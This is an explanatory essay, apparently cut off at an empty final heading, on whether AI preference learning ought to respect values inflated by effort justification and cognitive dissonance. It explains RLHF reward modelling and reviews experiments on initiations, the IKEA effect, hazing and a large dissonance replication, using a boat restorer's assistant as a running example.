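# Whether preference learning should respect values that may be dissonance artifacts

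## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

People often value a thing more because they worked or suffered to get it. One explanation, which psychologists have argued over since the 1950s, is that the mind raises the value of the outcome to justify the effort or suffering. Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons, so that a machine can act on it. When a machine learns from someone whose past effort has shaped her wants, it is not obvious whether the machine should count the extra value like any other or treat it as a distortion.

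A woman might spend nine years restoring a wooden boat that every surveyor calls ordinary, and still refuse to exchange it for a better one.

Personal AI assistants have made her case practical. Dots, OpenAI's assistants in ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI says in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "learn what matters to you", and one of its examples is an assistant that watches for apartments matching a user's budget and preferences. Suppose the restorer's assistant watches boat listings in the same way. It finds a boat that is better than hers on every point a surveyor would check, at a price she could cover by selling her own.

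The assistant could plan around her attachment by assuming she will keep the boat, passing over the listing and looking for a cheaper mooring. It could instead treat the attachment as a bias, assume that the nine years have inflated her estimate of the boat, lower that estimate and urge her to make the exchange. Or it could show her the listing and ask whether she wants to hear about such offers at all. The right choice depends partly on why she values the boat so much, and the best-known theory about that involves discomfort.

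### Cognitive dissonance and effort justification

The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. He used the term "cognition" for anything a person knows or believes about the world, herself or her own behavior. Two cognitions are dissonant when, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. *Cognitive Dissonance Theory* (Kretchmar, 2021) repeats Festinger's example of a smoker who believes that smoking is bad for her health but continues to smoke. The conflict causes discomfort, which drives her to resolve the conflict, much as hunger drives a person to look for food. In the simplest case, she changes one of the two cognitions, either by quitting smoking or by deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

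For the restorer, the two cognitions are "I gave this boat nine years" and "this boat is ordinary". She cannot take back the nine years, so the pressure is to change her opinion of the boat. Kretchmar describes this as the general pattern, since behavior is hard to change and attitudes usually change to fit it. Festinger tied the size of the discomfort to the proportion of dissonant to consonant cognitions, weighted by importance, so nine years on an ordinary boat should trouble her more than a wasted afternoon would.

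The theory explains how effort could raise a value, such as the restorer's opinion of her boat, but does not guarantee that it will in any particular case. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) lists three ways to reduce dissonance that Festinger allowed. A person can change one of the conflicting cognitions, add new ones that fit, or make the whole conflict matter less. The restorer might come to think the boat is finer than the surveyors admit. Or she might tell herself that the work taught her joinery, or that it took only weekends, and either thought would ease the discomfort without changing her opinion of the boat. The paper also notes that Festinger did not say when people would take one route over another.

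Psychologists call it effort justification when people value an outcome more because they worked or suffered to get it. They study it by having people choose to go through something unpleasant to reach a goal, then measuring how much those people like the goal. In the closely related IKEA effect, people value an object more because they made or assembled it themselves. The restorer fits both descriptions, since she suffered for the boat and built much of it herself.

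Here, "dissonance artifact" means a value, or the part of its strength, that exists because it reduced dissonance rather than because of what the valued thing is like. The definition includes strength because dissonance may explain only part of an attachment. The boat owner presumably liked wooden boats before she bought this one. Perhaps she would always have refused to trade it for a slightly better boat, and now refuses to trade it for a far better one. In that case, only the increase in her attachment might be an artifact, and an assistant that disregarded the whole attachment would disregard too much.

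Her reason for keeping the boat also matters. She may think the surveyors are wrong and that hers is among the best boats of its type. This is a merit belief, a belief about how good a thing is by standards that others share, and it can be false. Or she may agree with the surveyors and still refuse to part with the boat because of the nine years. This is a special attachment, which means she values this particular boat because of her own history with it, without claiming that anyone else should value it as much. A surveyor's report can count against the merit belief, but it doesn't contradict the special attachment. She refuses to trade in both cases, so a machine that learns from choices can't tell from the refusal alone which one explains it.

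### How a machine learns what people prefer

The best-known method of preference learning for chat assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They started from the difficulty of specifying a goal in code. For example, it is hard to define a well-scrambled egg, but much easier to look at two attempts and say which is better.

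Their procedure had three parts, all running at once. A person watched two clips of the system's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, called them equal, or said she could not compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds on the average pair. The researchers fitted a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score outputs, so that the clips people preferred tended to get higher scores. Meanwhile, the system adjusted its behavior to earn as much predicted reward as it could, and its new behavior supplied new clips to compare. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

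With language models, people compare pieces of text instead of clips. Lambert (2025) describes the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers begin with a model that can already follow instructions. Annotators, the people paid to compare or rate AI outputs for training, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use those choices to train a second language model, altered to output a single number, to score answers. They then have the first model generate many answers and use reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring kind more likely.

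In the comparison step, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, so an annotator can pick the less bad of two wrong answers and the training will still use that choice. Annotators sometimes grade how much better one answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before they train the reward model. AI models now also supply part of the preference data, though Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems is unknown.

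To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score $r$, that share becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(A) - r(B))\big)}$$

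If the reward model scores answer A half a point above answer B, it predicts that a judge will choose A about 62% of the time, because $1/(1+\exp(-0.5)) \approx 1/1.61 \approx 0.62$. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 100.5 and 100 give the same prediction as 0.5 and 0. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

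In training, developers run the calculation in reverse, since they have the choices and need the scores. They adjust the reward model until it assigns the highest probability it can to the choices annotators made. (Formally, they minimize the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator picked.) If annotators pick A over B in about 62 of 100 comparisons, the score gap that best fits that pair alone is about half a point.

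A score gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one thing over another, not quite how much they care. The fitted gap will be large if every annotator has a faint preference for A, and close to zero if half love A and half love B. The formula also contains nothing about people's reasons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, but random answers fall equally on both sides, so a leaning that always goes the same way still counts as a preference. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists what is compressed into the single number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, the annotator's psychology and the interface the annotator used.

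Human judgment can reach the restorer's assistant by two routes. Annotators who never met her helped shape its general habits, such as whether it tends to defer, argue or ask. It then learns about her in particular from her own messages and choices. Dissonance could matter on both routes, as the annotators' dissonance over the work of judging answers on the first and the restorer's over the boat on the second.

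Both routes also assume that the person already has a preference. Lambert cautions that people's preferences drift with experience and are influenced by how a screen displays the options. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it while answering the question rather than recalling a stable one. If the restorer has never thought about trading her boat before the assistant brings it up, asking her partly creates the preference she reports.

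One response is to aim the machine at people's idealized preferences instead of their present choices. An idealized preference is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. For the restorer, it is what she would want about the boat if she knew all the relevant facts, including why she is so attached to it, and reasoned about them without mistakes. She might still keep the boat. Theories of idealization differ over which conditions to include.

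### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The argument that the assistant should ignore the restorer's attachment because it is "just dissonance" combines several claims that need different kinds of support.

The psychological part of the claim is that effort makes people value things more, and that they do so because it reduces dissonance. Either half could be false. The restorer may have worked on the boat for nine years because she already loved it. Or the work may have made her value it more for another reason, such as psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own, whoever legally owns it. Experiments can provide evidence on this, at least for mugs and puzzles if not for nine-year restorations.

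The further claim that a value with such an origin deserves less weight is philosophical. An argument for it would be a debunking argument, which holds that a belief or value loses its support once its cause is known. Even if psychologists fully explained how the restorer's attachment arose, someone would still have to argue that this origin is a defect. The argument may also work differently for a merit belief, which is meant to capture a fact about the boat, than for a special attachment, which is not.

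Another question is whether machines learn these values at all. That depends partly on how the training works and partly on whether annotators or AI judges score an answer higher when effort has gone into it, which researchers can measure. The effect could be strong in people who restore boats but absent in people who spend a few seconds comparing two clips.

Answering one of these questions may not settle the others, and this matters for design. If dissonance turns out to have little to do with effort and value, the label "artifact" would no longer fit the restorer's attachment, but her assistant would still have found a better boat and have to decide whether to mention it. And even if values of this kind deserve full weight, a reward model should not necessarily learn them from annotators. The restorer's nine years are part of her history with her own boat, whereas an annotator who overrates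 an answer because it was tiresome to evaluate adds something to the score that the eventual user has no reason to want.

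## What studies show about effort and attachment

Studies of effort and attachment face a selection problem: people who accept hardship for something may have wanted it more to begin with. In a boatyard, for example, the owners who had worked longest on their boats would probably also be the fondest of them. This wouldn't show that the work had made them fond, because owners who cared less may have sold up after the first winter and no longer be there to ask.

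Selective dropout alone can create a large difference in average enthusiasm. Suppose a rowing club has 100 applicants, ten at each level of enthusiasm from 1 to 10. If the club takes everyone, its members average 5.5. If it makes applicants row at five every morning for a month, and everyone below 7 drops out, the remaining members average 8.5, although nobody has become more enthusiastic.

Researchers address this by choosing at random who goes through the hardship. Each group should then have about the same mix of keen and lukewarm people, so a difference that appears afterwards probably comes from the hardship.

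### Initiations

*The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) reports an experiment with 63 college women who had agreed to join discussions on the psychology of sex. The experimenter randomly assigned them to three groups of 21. Women in the first group had to read aloud to him 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels. Those in the second read five words that related to sex but were not obscene, and those in the third joined without a test. He told the women in the first two groups that he screened newcomers because embarrassment had spoiled earlier discussions. He then told each of them that she had passed, and that the existing members had joined before the test was introduced, so that she would not like them more for having gone through it too.

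Each woman then put on headphones and listened to what she believed was her new group in session. It was a recording, the same for everyone, of three students talking haltingly about the sexual behavior of animals. Aronson and Mills had designed it to be "one of the most worthless and uninteresting discussions imaginable". The women rated the discussion and its members on 17 scales that ran from 0 to 15, and the researchers added up the ratings. The totals averaged 195.3 after the severe test, 171.1 after the mild one and 166.7 with no test. On a single scale, that is about 11.5 against 10.1 and 9.8. (Even the women who had suffered nothing were fairly kind to the recording.)

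One of the averages printed in Aronson and Mills's paper must be wrong. Nine of the scales concerned the discussion and eight concerned the members, and the paper gives an average for each part as well as for the total. For the women who took no test, the parts are 80.2 and 89.9, which add up to 170.1, but the printed total is 166.7. The parts for the other two groups add up correctly. The paper's significance tests are consistent with all three doubtful numbers, so we can't tell which one is wrong. The error matters little for the conclusion. If the true total is 170.1, the gap between the severe test and no test shrinks from 28.6 points to 25.2, and a gap that large would still occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

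The comparison between the severe and mild tests is more informative because both groups took a test and passed it. The severe group's ratings were 24.2 points higher. With only 21 women in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 3 to 45 points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the severe test raised the ratings, but it gives only a very imprecise estimate of how much.

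The severe test also differed from the mild one in ways other than unpleasantness. Science writer Simon Oxenham lists several other explanations in the British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015). The explicit passages may have aroused the women or made them curious about the group. The women may also have dreaded what was coming and felt relieved when it was tame, or found a dull conversation pleasant after reading obscenities to a stranger.

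Gerard and Mathewson, in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), tried to rule out explanations of this kind. They replaced the sexual reading with electric shocks and the recording with an equally worthless discussion of cheating in college. Half of the participants believed the shocks were part of a screening test for a discussion club. The other half believed they were just in a psychology experiment, so the shocks did not get them into anything. Within each half, some participants received weak shocks and others received shocks that most of them called "extremely unpleasant".

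Strong shocks led to higher ratings of the discussion and the people in it among the would-be club members, but not among the other participants. This counts heavily against relief and contrast as explanations, because both groups had just been through the same shocks and should have been affected alike. Gerard and Mathewson also varied whether initiates heard that they had passed or failed. Those who heard that they had passed liked the group less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the pleasure of passing explained their liking for the group.

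Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. *Effects of Initiation Severity and Interest on Group Attitudes* (1974) describes an experiment in which women liked the group's members most after a severe initiation. Men did not, and they were least interested in continuing with the group after a severe one. Kamau, in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (2013), found that people identified with the group no more after a severe initiation than after a mild one, and that severity did not significantly change their ratings of the discussion.

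Oxenham discounts Kamau's failure to find the effect because the initiation consisted of subtraction problems, and real initiations are far nastier. That is a reasonable defense of the claim about initiations, but it applies less well to the boat restorer. Nine years of sanding and varnishing probably have more in common with a long session of arithmetic than with electric shocks, so Kamau's result may be the more relevant one there.

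### Things people make themselves

The woman with the boat put her effort into the object itself, and a separate line of experiments tests how that kind of effort affects attachment. *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011) gave the effect its name and reported four experiments on it.

In the first experiment, some of the 52 students assembled a plain black IKEA storage box and others inspected one already assembled. Everyone then bid real money for the box. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. A student's bid affected whether she bought the box but not the price, so she had no reason to bid less than it was worth to her. Builders bid $0.78 on average and non-builders $0.48. Builders also said they liked the box more, at 3.8 against 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

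A second experiment, with 106 people, used origami. Makers folded a frog or a crane from an instruction sheet and bid an average of $0.23 for their own work. Other people bid $0.05 for the same pieces. A third group bid $0.27 for frogs and cranes made by two experienced folders. The makers therefore valued their own beginner work about as highly as other people valued the experienced folders' work.

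The researchers then tested whether makers thought their origami was worth that much or bid high only to avoid losing it. They had 14 more students fold cranes, bid for them, and guess what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid $0.19 and guessed $0.21, so they apparently expected others to value the cranes about as much as they did. This looks more like a belief about the cranes' merit than a special attachment, but 14 people is a very small sample for such an important point.

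In the third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received a set already built, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Each student then bid against their partner for both sets, and the higher bidder paid what they had bid.

| What the participant did | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
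| Received the set already built | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built the set, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the builders showed a statistically significant preference for their own set. Those who took their sets apart had done the most work and handled the pieces longest, but they bid only slightly more than people who had built nothing. Builders also bid more for their partner's set than people with ready-made sets did, so part of the increase may have come from a general liking for Lego after a few enjoyable minutes with it, regardless of who had built the set.

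In the last experiment, 39 participants worked on a storage box, but the researchers asked some of them to stop two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average for their box, while those who had to stop bid $0.59. An unfinished box is worth slightly less because the buyer still has to complete it, but two easy steps can hardly explain an 87-cent difference. People who called themselves keen on do-it-yourself bid somewhat more in general, but the researchers found no sign that finishing mattered more to them than to others.

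If the same is true of boats as of boxes, the restorer may be attached to her boat in large part because she finished it. Someone who also worked for nine years but gave up with the hull half-planked might feel no such attachment.

These experiments are small, and their estimates are imprecise. The 30-cent gap in the first one has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 cents to 58 cents. Builders in the last experiment bid nearly twice as much for an IKEA storage box as builders in the first, even though both groups had done the same thing. That difference is more than double the effect the first experiment measured. Small experiments also reach statistical significance only if they happen to measure a large gap, so if journals mostly publish significant results, the published gaps will be too large on average.

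The IKEA experiments need to be checked against results from other teams, especially since a journal retracted an unrelated paper that Ariely had co-authored, in 2021, over unreliable data. The retraction is not evidence of any fault in the IKEA experiments, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on them alone.

Other teams have also found the effect. Sarstedt and colleagues tested the same idea with different materials in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) and again found that people would pay more for things they had assembled themselves. The researchers attribute this to psychological ownership.

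Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, has pooled the wider literature in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Sarstedt and colleagues' experiment is in it, with 103 people and bracelets made on a small loom, and so are experiments with paper planes, milkshakes, key rings, T-shirts, skis and investment portfolios. Across the 45 studies that measured how much people valued the product, the average effect was d = 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.69. The statistic *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individuals within a group:

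$$d = \frac{\text{average of builders} - \text{average of non-builders}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

At an effect size of d = 0.57, a randomly chosen builder would value the product more than a randomly chosen non-builder about 66% of the time, assuming valuations are normally distributed. With no effect, it would be 50%. The average effect is large enough to notice, but the two groups overlap a lot, and many builders value the product less than many non-builders do.

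Pelled also found signs that weak results are missing from the literature. If researchers published everything, small studies would scatter evenly around the average, but in Pelled's data too few fall below it. A method called trim and fill estimates how many studies are missing on the low side, adds imaginary ones to restore the balance, and recalculates the average. This lowered it from 0.57 to 0.38, or from about 66% to 61%. The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the method assumes that the imbalance comes from unpublished studies. It could also arise if researchers who expected strong effects from a task tended to run smaller experiments. Still, 0.38 is a more sensible working figure than 0.57, and its confidence interval (0.25 to 0.51) is well above zero.

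The studies' results also vary far more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from Pelled's figures suggests that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.3, even before any correction for missing studies. That range is a better guide than the average to what would happen with wooden boats.

Not all of the pooled effect comes from labor, either. In 26 of the 45 studies, people customized the product, for example by choosing the design of a T-shirt. A T-shirt that someone designs for herself should suit her better than a random one, which would be a good reason to pay more for it. But the average was nearly the same in the 19 studies without customization (0.56), so better fit can't be the whole explanation. When Pelled split the studies further, the effect was largest for physical products that people assembled without customizing (0.75)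 and smallest for digital products that they assembled without customizing (0.29), where the data were also compatible with no effect.

The restorer probably did some of both. She may have rebuilt the cabin with more headroom because she is tall, and a surveyor would not count that in the boat's value. An assistant that attributed the whole gap between her valuation and the surveyor's to effort would be wrong about the headroom.

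### When effort lowers value

None of this overturns the more ordinary finding that people dislike effort and want to be rewarded for it. When the reward is the same, they usually choose the option that takes less work, and they value a reward less the more work it requires. Psychologists call this effort discounting.

Discounting appears mostly when people decide whether to do the work, and the IKEA effect mostly after they have done it. A person may also dislike the work and love the result. The restorer could pay a yard to strip the last of the old varnish because she hates the job, and still value the hull more because she stripped most of it herself. A machine that learned only from the payment would correctly infer that she dislikes stripping varnish, but it would be wrong to infer that she would rather have a boat that had never needed it.

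Zheng and Tang (2026), in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, studied both moments in the same 40 people. Participants rapidly pressed a button with the little finger of their weaker hand, at levels from 10% to 90% of their personal maximum. If they succeeded, they had a 50% chance of winning a small sum, between 0.2 and 1 yuan. Half of the rounds were for themselves and half were for a stranger they believed was in the same study.

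In a separate task, the participants chose between doing such work for a larger sum and taking 0.1 yuan without working. As discounting predicts, they chose an option less often the more effort it required, and they were less willing overall to work for the stranger than for themselves. Afterwards, they reported liking the harder levels of effort less.

The researchers also used scalp electrodes to record the reward positivity, a change in voltage about a third of a second after people learn whether they have won. It is larger for wins than for misses. When a large sum was at stake for the stranger, this response was clearly weaker the harder the participant had worked. It tended to grow with effort when a large sum was for the participant, but that trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). With small sums, effort made no difference, whoever the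 money was for.

The contrast between working for oneself and working for someone else is the firmer result, because the difference between the two trends was significant. The evidence that effort makes one's own rewards more valuable is weaker. When Zheng and Tang divided participants by how strongly effort put them off in the choice task, the only significant increase for rewards to oneself appeared among the people whom effort put off most, and only for small sums, where the whole-group analysis had found no significant increase. Zheng and Tang take this as support for a dissonance account, since those people had the most to justify. With 40 participants, a pattern this inconsistent between analyses could easily fail to replicate.

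*The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* (Harmon-Jones, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with the same brain measure that gives further reason for doubt. The researchers gave 82 people either an easy or a harder version of a number-judging task, with a reward of 40 Australian cents for some rounds. The response to reward was nearly the same in both groups (d = 0.02). Within the harder version, people who found the task more difficult did show a larger response, which the researchers read as partial support for their prediction. But perceived difficulty was not randomly assigned, so the selection problem arises here too. Perhaps the people who most wanted the money tried hardest, and this led to both the feeling of difficulty and the larger brain response.

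Harmon-Jones and colleagues fairly point out that their manipulation was weak. People rated the harder task only 4.6 out of 7 for difficulty, compared with 3.7 for the easy one. It may also matter that the reward was money. One 40-cent payment is as good as any other, however a person earned it, so people have little reason to become attached to a particular one. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether effort increases attachment to an object such as a boat.

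Effort can also attract people before they make it, when it should put them off. Olivola and Shafir (2011), in *The Martyrdom Effect*, found that people will donate more to a charity when they expect to suffer in raising the money than when they expect the process to be easy and pleasant. They found the same effect in the laboratory, with real money and actual pain. The effort in these studies benefited others, and Zheng and Tang found that effort made for others reduced the response to reward. The experiments differ in many ways, including who benefited (a charity or a stranger) and what was measured (donations or brain responses), so they don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to state a general rule about when effort adds value and when it reduces it.

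### Attachments that last for years

Almost all of these experiments took place in a single session, and they don't show how the effect scales with greater effort. In Aronson and Mills's experiment, the mild test raised ratings by almost nothing over no test, although Norton and colleagues take effort justification to predict that value rises in step with effort. The extra 30 cents for assembling a storage box is therefore no basis for estimating the effect of nine years of effort. Norton and colleagues tested only cheap things and leave open whether the effect holds for expensive ones, though they expect it to. Their example is a homeowner who lays a brick path by hand and believes it adds far more to the price of the house than a buyer would pay.

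Parents are closer to the restorer in how long they work and how much they spend. Eibach and Mock, in *Idealizing parenthood to rationalize parental investments* (2011), tested whether thinking about the cost of children makes parents think better of parenthood. They recruited 80 mothers and fathers with a child under 18, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Myth of Joyful Parenthood*. Some parents considered only the financial costs of raising a child, while others also considered the long-term benefits of having children. The parents who considered only the costs agreed more with idealized statements about parenthood.

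In Eibach and Mock's second study, parents who had considered only the costs said they enjoyed time with their children more and planned to spend more leisure time with them. A comparison group that heard about neither costs nor benefits also reported less enjoyment than the costs-only group. This makes it more likely that thinking about the costs raised parents' enthusiasm than that hearing about the benefits lowered it.

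This design has an advantage over surveys of devoted parents. Everyone in the studies already had children, and the researchers controlled what each parent read, so only chance should have made parents in the costs-only group keener to begin with. But the studies measured the same-day effect of being reminded of the costs, not the effect of the costs themselves, and the increase may have faded within days. The questions were also about parenthood and time with children, not how much a parent values this child over any other, which would be closer to the restorer's refusal to trade.

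Even so, the second study suggests that an assistant could strengthen a supposed bias by trying to correct it. In Scientific American's *The Myth of Joyful Parenthood*, Eibach describes parents who convince themselves that time with their children is enjoyable and then spend more of it with them. If boat owners respond in the same way, telling the restorer how much time and money she has put into an ordinary boat might make her more attached to it. Her next choices would then show a stronger preference than the one the assistant started with.

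Fraternities offer a natural test of the idea that began this research. Many haze new members, which can include exhausting exercise, menial work, heavy drinking and beatings with a paddle, and members often defend hazing by saying it binds the group together. In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), Cimino and Thomas followed six successive groups of recruits through the induction at one American fraternity, which lasted about ten weeks for each group. At five points the recruits rated how harsh and how much fun the induction had been, and how close they felt to one another and to the chapter. Because solidarity can mean many things, the researchers measured it in seven ways.

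The recruits grew closer over the ten weeks, but the harshness contributed little. Cimino told Mahapatra (2022), in *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*, that severity had slight positive links with solidarity, "but they're dwarfed" by how much fun the recruits were having. For the boat, the comparison would be between the misery of the work and its pleasures. Nine years of restoration presumably included good days on the water and friends at the yard, and these could have deepened her attachment even if she had no suffering to justify.

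The study covered only one fraternity, and the researchers did not assign recruits to harsher or milder initiations. Recruits in the same group presumably went through much the same ordeal. If so, the study depends largely on how harsh each recruit found it, and a recruit who already disliked the members may well have found it harsher. That would hide any positive effect of severity. Solidarity is also not quite the same as valuing membership, since a recruit could resent the people who paddled him and still value having got in.

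In Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing Co-Authored by Kent State Researcher*, Cimino suggests that hazing may also serve to drive out the less committed. The same thing happens in the rowing club example, but fraternities might be doing it on purpose. If he is right, fraternities with severe initiations could have more devoted members than fraternities without them, and those members could sincerely credit the ordeal for their devotion, even if it had changed nobody's feelings.

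Studies of painful religious rituals raise the same difficulty. *The Fire-Walker's High* examines an annual ten-day festival in a Hindu community in Mauritius. Some devotees push skewers through their cheeks, and participants walk barefoot for hours over hot asphalt before the fire-walkers cross a bed of glowing charcoal. The researchers compared fire-walkers with people who had joined only the procession and with spectators. The festival involves hardship that no ethics committee would let a psychologist impose. But people were not randomly assigned to walk on the charcoal, and those who did probably differed from the spectators long before the festival, in devotion or in what they hoped to gain.

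In *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues (2025) asked 369 people to estimate the costs and benefits of either hiking or taking part in Kavadi, a painful ritual that Tamil Hindus perform there. Some were Tamils, and others were Christians, for whom the ritual belongs to another group. The Tamils estimated Kavadi's physical costs as lower than the Christians did and its benefits as greater, but they estimated its material costs as higher.

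If people hold such views before they ever take part, then participants may be sacrificing less than outsiders think, for something they expect to be worth more, and so have less to justify. But people who have performed the ritual, or watched their families do so, may judge it painless and worthwhile partly because they have already justified it. A single round of questions can't separate these two explanations. The surveyor who sees an enormous sacrifice in the restorer's nine years is in the same position as the Christians in Mauritius. The restorer may have regarded most of those weekends as time well spent even as she was living them.

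Selection bias is also likely to be worse for long attachments than for short ones. A student folding a paper crane has little opportunity to drop out, but someone restoring a boat for nine years could quit any weekend. When owners give up and sell their boats, those who remain look more devoted on average. The evidence is therefore weakest for the attachments people care about most, and random assignment can't help much because researchers can't assign people to restore boats for a decade.

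Researchers could improve on existing studies by asking people how much they value a boat on the day they buy it, repeating the question every year, and staying in touch with those who give up. They could then compare each owner's later answers with her first. An increase would not prove that effort was the cause, since better varnish and happy summers would also raise the answers, but researchers could no longer mistake enthusiasm an owner had from the start for enthusiasm that developed later. An assistant that the restorer sets up in the ninth year has only her present attachment as evidence, with no first answer for comparison.

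## Whether cognitive dissonance is the cause

Even if the nine years of work made the restorer fonder of her boat, dissonance is only one possible cause. The competing explanations make different predictions about a shipwright who did the same nine years of work on the same boat for good wages. His wages explain the effort, so he doesn't need to justify it by loving the boat. If dissonance raised the restorer's opinion of the boat, it should have raised his much less, or not at all. Under some of the other explanations, he could be nearly as attached to the boat as she is.

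### Dissonance

The restorer should feel more discomfort at having given nine years to an ordinary boat if she took on the work freely, since a person who had no choice can blame the lack of choice instead. Psychologists have often tested the role of choice with essays rather than hard work. They asked students to argue for a policy they disliked, and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. They usually found that students who felt free to refuse ended up liking the policy more than the others did.

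Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) report the largest test of this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They modeled it on an experiment that Croyle and Cooper published in 1983, which had ten people in each group and found a very large effect (d = 2.40). For the new test, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, of whom 3,822 remained in the main analysis after exclusions.

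In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees. Two groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments for the increase. The experimenter simply told the low-choice group to begin, but reminded the high-choice group that the task was voluntary and asked each student to agree to it. A third group was just as free to refuse, but its members wrote a neutral essay about other policies the university might look into. Afterwards, the groups gave these average ratings:

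| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Favored the disliked policy (1–9) | Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High choice, argued for the policy | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Low choice, argued for the policy | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| High choice, neutral essay | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

The high-choice group felt freer, as the researchers intended, but liked the policy no more than the low-choice group did. The difference in liking was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), whereas earlier meta-analyses of this method had reported effects of 0.51 and 0.81. Arguing for the policy did, however, leave students about half a point more favorable to it than writing the neutral essay did (d = 0.26 for the high-choice group).

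Dissonance could explain that half point, since Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency more than choice. But the students may also have persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may decide that one or two are good. Or the students may have inferred their opinions from their own behavior, as an observer would, which the psychologist Daryl Bem called self-perception. Any of these could also be true of the restorer, who has presumably spent years explaining to friends why this boat is worth saving.

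Vaidis and colleagues point out that neither alternative requires discomfort, and the students who argued for the policy did feel more uncomfortable and more conflicted. But this doesn't show that the discomfort changed anyone's mind. In the high-choice group, the students who felt worst were the least favorable to the policy afterwards. If discomfort had produced the gap between the high-choice and neutral-essay groups, adjusting for it should have shrunk the gap, but the gap grew slightly. This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, because the students who most hated the policy probably found the essay most unpleasant and were also the hardest to persuade.

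Two dissonance researchers, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, objected that the low-choice group did not have low choice. Its average rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. If so, both groups would have changed their minds for the same reason, and comparing them would not show whether dissonance was the cause.

In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply for the replication team. They concede that their low-choice group felt freer than those in most earlier studies, but they found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group felt freer still, and the researchers had interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory. Psychologists have also never agreed on how perceived freedom and attitude change are related. If attitudes change steadily more as people feel freer, the two-point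 gap in perceived freedom between the groups should have produced at least a small difference in attitudes. The objection that the low-choice group felt too free is stronger if attitudes change only above some threshold of perceived freedom and both groups were above it.

Among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer favored it more afterwards, according to a reanalysis of the same data. But the researchers could assign only the instructions, not how free students felt. As Sleegers and colleagues note, students with strong opinions may have felt less free and been less willing to change their minds.

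The older studies were too small to settle the dispute. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 experiments that used this method and found a median of 13.5 people per group. An experiment needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology (d = 0.43), and none of the earlier experiments had that many. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching chapter that Vaidis co-wrote, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues seem right to conclude that the replication does not invalidate the theory but does cast doubt on the essay method as a way to study it.

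The replication tested essay writing, and its result is a reason to be less confident in dissonance theory generally. But the students did not work or suffer to get something they could become attached to, so the study did not test effort justification. The best evidence that dissonance explains effort justification is still Gerard and Mathewson's 1966 finding that strong shocks raised people's ratings of a club's discussion only when they believed the shocks were part of getting in. That experiment deserves a replication on the scale of the essay study.

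### Choosing between similar things

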